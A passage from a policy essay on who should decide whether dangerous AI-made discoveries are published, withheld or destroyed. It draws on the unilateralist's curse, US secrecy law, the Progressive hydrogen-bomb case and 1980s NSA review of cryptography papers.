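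Destroying the official stocks of smallpox would not have destroyed every copy of the virus. In 2014 workers at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of it from the 1950s. People can cite this discovery as a reason to keep the official stocks, because the world may need the virus to prepare for an outbreak if unknown stocks exist, or as a reason to destroy them, because it shows how easily a laboratory loses track of what it stores. Similarly, a result that an AI company believes it has deleted might remain in backups, chat logs or old emails.

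Destroying every vial of smallpox might not eliminate the virus permanently, because its genetic sequence would remain. But Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) explains that recreating smallpox would take deliberate laboratory work. A laptop, by contrast, could replace the list of toxic molecules overnight. Destroying the virus would have put a real obstacle in an attacker's way while leaving scientists with the sequence and the vaccines. The holder of a dangerous AI result may sometimes be able to do something similar by deleting the ready-to-use version and keeping what defenders need.

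### When each choice wins

Publishing at once is best when the danger is very unlikely or a delay would be very harmful. In the worked example, with a loss of 3,000 and no risk of a leak, publishing now is better than waiting for a perfect test only if the chance of danger is below about one in 300. Most pure mathematics is probably well below that threshold, while a new method for attacking software is almost certainly above it. Publishing at once is also better when attackers already have the result and defenders don't.

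Publishing only an outline is best when readers can benefit from it but can't use it to rebuild the dangerous part. Suppose the outline provides 40 of the 100 units of benefit immediately, and the other 60 must wait for the test. If the result is harmless, the public gets 94 units, compared with 90 if everything is withheld until the test. Publishing the outline is better than withholding everything only if an attacker has less than about a 2.5 per cent chance of working out a dangerous result from it. This is hard to ensure when the attacker has a good AI model, so the holder should first try the reconstruction with its own model.

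Withholding the whole result is best when a good test is likely to arrive soon and the holder can keep the secret until then. Someone has to be working on the test, and the holder needs a date to stop waiting for it. Withholding is also best when defenders need time for repairs, even if nobody doubts the danger, as with the cryptographic weaknesses.

Destruction is best when the possible loss is enormous, no reliable test is expected soon, and defenders would gain nothing from the result. The result must also be hard for others to find or regenerate, or deleting it will achieve very little. Few AI results are likely to meet all of these conditions, because a result that one model found easily can usually be found by another. The most likely candidates are ready-to-use designs for weapons that nobody can defend against, especially if the holder doubts that its successors will be as careful.

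## Who should decide what is held back?

An organisation can think carefully about whether to publish a result and still decide wrongly. If several organisations hold the same result, a mistake by any one of them is enough to make it public. Suppose five companies have separately found the same dangerous method, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten companies it is 65 per cent.

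*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can happen without greed or recklessness. In its model, everyone wants what is best for the public and nobody's estimates are biased, but the most optimistic holder decides for all the others. Their example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, partly to hunt them. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

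Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk, by the same arithmetic. If a result is safe, but each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of thinking it dangerous and can veto its release, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

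| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous result | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Any one of five can publish | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |
| A majority of five | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

The majority vote does so well only because the five companies make independent mistakes. If they all follow the same AI model's advice, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance of error will be 10 per cent under every rule.

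### Avoiding the curse

Holders can start by sharing what they know, in the hope that they will come to agree. This is awkward when the result is dangerous, because they may disagree about whether to tell others, and they may not know who else has it. A government can help if several companies report their discoveries to the same officials, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Those officials can notice that two companies have made the same discovery even if neither has told the other.

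A holder that can't consult anyone can correct its own judgement instead. It should estimate the value of publishing as if every other holder had decided against it, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple example to calculate how much more cautious this should make holders, measuring value in units of the typical error in an estimate. A lone holder should publish if its estimate is above zero. With two holders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

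Holders can also leave the decision to the group and abide by it even when they think it wrong, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 by agreeing to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

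It is hard to say who should have a vote. If only the organisations that hold a result can vote, people who thought the research too dangerous to begin and the millions it might affect have no say. A vote also fails if somebody ignores it. If one of the five companies publishes whenever it thinks a result is safe, whatever the others decide, the chance of releasing a dangerous result rises from 0.9 per cent back to about 10 per cent.

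One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, although most colleagues who could have done the same presumably thought it was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than their failures, and that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. The kind of secret also matters, because voters needed to know what their government had done in Vietnam but rarely need to know a working method of attack.

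Two online essays make other objections. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people acting separately can largely avoid the curse if they allow for it. That is right, and the original paper says much the same, but it helps little if one of the five holders has never heard of the problem.

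### Four possible deciders

A company, a government, a panel of scientists or an international body could decide what to hold back. They differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and who can hold them accountable.

| Decider | What it knows | What it might gain | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The result, what it cost, and how easily its model could find it again | Publicity, sales, and private use of the result | Its owners and directors |
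| A government | Threats from other countries, but less about most sciences | Better spying and a lead over other countries | Voters, legislators and courts, if they find out |
| A panel of scientists | The subject, and whatever the holder shows it | Reputation, and progress in its own field | Whoever appointed it |
| An international body | What its members choose to share | Whatever each member country wants | Its member governments |

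The company that produces a result knows the most about it, but also has the strongest reasons to misjudge it. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining why the company took on the Navier–Stokes problem after the rumour about Anthropic: "we were curious if ours could do it too". A company that spends millions of dollars to match a rival will want to announce its success quickly. Woit proposes that anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents should have to explain exactly how they did it. If a result were withheld, that explanation would help an outside reviewer judge how soon others might find it.

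A company can also profit from a secret it never publishes. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared during the week of the encryption warnings. Anyone who knew the warnings were coming could have made money on both. There is no report that anyone did, but whoever decides when to reveal such a weakness, in a company or a government, should not be allowed to trade on it.

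Companies may also want to hide results that embarrass them. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes limited, anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that AI companies leave some safety research unpublished or embargo it for long periods, partly because of public relations.

Some people object to companies deciding at all. Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that no company should have the power to limit what a society can decide about its own security. They were discussing a model that Anthropic had kept from general sale, but the objection is at least as strong for a withheld discovery, because outsiders may not know the discovery exists.

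A government has more right to decide on behalf of the public, but it has interests of its own. The NSA breaks codes, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. When OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their findings, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". People in Brazil and Kenya rely on the same cryptography but can't vote in American elections.

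A panel of scientists is often the best judge of whether a danger is real, but it usually has no power to enforce its judgment. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers could only advise, and OpenAI followed the advice of the mathematicians' advisory group only where it chose to.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the most permissive country decides for the rest. An international body seems like the natural remedy, though such bodies can move slowly, as the WHO's long indecision over smallpox shows.

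Komaitis (2026), in *Who Governs the People Who Can Break the Internet?*, prefers the example of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the group began discussing it that July. By May 2014, after a final review that produced more than a thousand emails, it had declared mass surveillance an attack that engineers should design against. Ten months is quick for an international agreement. But because the group works in public, it could not examine a secret discovery, though it could write rules about whom a company must tell and how soon.

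### Secrecy orders on inventions

The United States has tried three ways of restricting research. The oldest still in force for inventions is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent on an invention that could harm national security, officials can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to describe the invention, even if the inventor worked privately and took no government money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, 6,471 of these secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* put the 2025 figure at 6,543 and said that only 18 of that year's orders covered inventions in which the government had no stake.

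Each secrecy order lasts a year, but an agency can renew it repeatedly by giving notice that the national interest requires it (Federal Register, 2025). This is a weak check, because the agencies that want the secrecy also decide whether it should continue. At the start of the 2017 fiscal year, 5,680 orders were in effect, and officials lifted only 28 of them that year, about one in 200 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

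Inventors have little power to resist secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a letter threatening a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the letter didn't explain why the order was issued, when it would end or whether Davida could appeal. Officials withdrew the order in June 1978 after a public outcry. Two other inventors sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in 2014 and settled for $63,000.

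The wartime orders that Gross studied seem to have kept inventions out of print, so this kind of law can work. But the 1951 Act applies only to people who want a patent. An AI company that finds a proof or a method of attack doesn't need to apply for one, and if it doesn't, officials can't use the Act to control what it publishes.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", or secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The writer, Howard Morland, wanted to show that government secrecy about the bomb was futile. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, and the government sued when the magazine refused.

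In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government, which wanted to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get one sooner. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom in a way that could be repaired later, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

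Warren first offered to appoint five mediators between the two sides: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They would see the secret passages and report within ten days. The two sides did not settle, and he banned publication of the passages.

The ban held for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* records that the government gave up after other newspapers published the secret. The magazine then printed its article. So the law delayed one publisher but couldn't stop the others. The case may also have helped foreign weapons designers, because the judge's public ruling confirmed that Morland had described ideas that were vital to the bomb and not available elsewhere.

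The Act defines secret data by subject, not by who produced them, so it would presumably cover a nuclear weapon design that an AI model put together from public sources. But it covers only nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that research on combining DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, and it urged the two sides to settle to set a good precedent for later disputes.

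### When cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA

The third approach was voluntary. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that letting people present papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, and the NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress the work. But the letter and the secrecy order on Davida's device alarmed researchers.

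In 1980 an education association set up a group of nine people, including Davida and the NSA's lawyer, to find a compromise. The group considered making cryptographers submit every paper to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because its members, none of whom had obtained a security clearance for the work, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

It recommended a trial of a simpler arrangement. Researchers would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the outcome.

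By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein gives several reasons why the scheme suited cryptography. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, most of them knew one another, and together they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The government also had an agency that understood every paper, and it had no such agency for most other sciences.

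Neither side was entirely happy with the plan. Davida voted against it because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried that somebody would publish a "blockbuster", a paper so far ahead of current knowledge that it would do serious damage before anyone could react. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later noted that NSA reviews of conference material, among other restrictions, had caused conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

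AI makes such a scheme harder to run because reviewers would have more papers to check. OpenAI's October release included 73 on theoretical computer science alone, nearly as many as all cryptographers published in a year around 1980, and they are much more likely to include a major breakthrough. But the scheme would also be easier to run in one respect, because reviewers would deal with only a handful of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic did consult the government about what to disclose and when. They had no equivalent of the five-person appeal committee, so if officials did ask the companies to pause this research, as Axios reported, no independent body could judge whether the request was justified.

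### Rules for AI-made discoveries in 2025 and 2026

Most recent rules and promises about AI concern models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to set minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These promises are voluntary, and none covers what a company should do with a dangerous discovery.

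When the two companies confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses, Clayton nevertheless cited the accord and said they had promised in it to act responsibly. He may be right about the spirit of the accord, but a promise to act responsibly doesn't settle whether a company should publish the name of a weak algorithm.

Just Security, an online law journal, reported that bills in Congress on the most powerful AI systems had repeatedly stalled in committee, and that the US government now depended on companies it would not regulate. No government or AI company is known to have issued a general rule for releasing AI-made discoveries in 2025 or 2026, and the rules for particular kinds of result are a patchwork.

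| AI-made result | Rule on releasing it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Atomic Energy Act | Yes, in the US |
| Invention in a US patent application | Invention Secrecy Act | Yes, in the US |
| Software flaw | Anthropic's own deadlines, for flaws that its models find | No |
| Mathematical proof | Recommendations from the mathematicians' advisory group | No |
| Attack on cryptography in use | None found | – |
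| New drug, material or organism that nobody tries to patent | None found | – |

Older laws might still apply to some of these. American export rules, for example, cover technical data as well as goods, and officials have used them to restrict academic talks. But neither a company with a new attack on a widely used cipher nor the official it calls has a published procedure to follow.

### Secret power and careless release

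Keeping a discovery secret can give its holder power over people who don't know about it. Someone with a practical attack on common encryption could read other people's messages for years without the victims noticing. Komaitis warns that a company that decided alone to withhold such a discovery could leave the rest of the world in a precarious position. He was writing about Anthropic's published lattice papers, but his point applies better to the secret findings. The worst case would be a company that told no one, because defenders would get no warning and outsiders wouldn't know whom to watch.

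Keeping a discovery among a few holders can also make careless release more likely in the end. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that when the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, it showed other countries that it could cut them off at will, and that they might turn to Chinese systems as a result. Similarly, a country that expects not to be told about a weakness has good reason to look for it itself. Each country that finds it could then publish or misuse it.

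A careless release, however, does immediate damage that nobody can undo. Warren's comparison of the two mistakes is still a good argument for holding back a dangerous result at first, but it weakens with time. As months pass, defenders finish their repairs and rivals catch up, so publication does less harm, while the people who know the secret have had longer to exploit it.

For most results neither danger is large, and the holder should publish. If officials had to approve every theorem and candidate drug, they would add another queue to the one for checking and gain a good deal of power. The decision is harder for the few results that are plainly dangerous, and it seems wrong to let the company alone decide whether to publish those.

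Warren's mediators and the appeal committee for cryptography papers suggest a better arrangement. Each would have been a small group that included people whom the advocates of secrecy had not chosen. Warren's mediators would also have had security clearance, which the nine people who designed the cryptography scheme lacked. A company could be required to report a dangerous result to a panel like this within days, and a majority of the panel could decide whether to hold it back.

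Each member of such a panel is another person who might leak the secret. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1 per cent a year for each person, five members add about a 5 per cent chance of a leak every year. If their vote cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the added risk of a leak cancels that gain after about two years, so the panel is most useful for short delays.

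The panel could also inform the public without revealing the secrets by publishing how many results it was holding back, in which broad fields and for how long. Schneier (2026) made a similar proposal for powerful models in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, calling for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall figures on what they can do. Most importantly, a result should become public when its time runs out unless a majority votes again to keep it secret. Under the 1951 Act, an agency can extend secrecy for another year just by giving notice, and thousands of inventions have stayed secret as a result.
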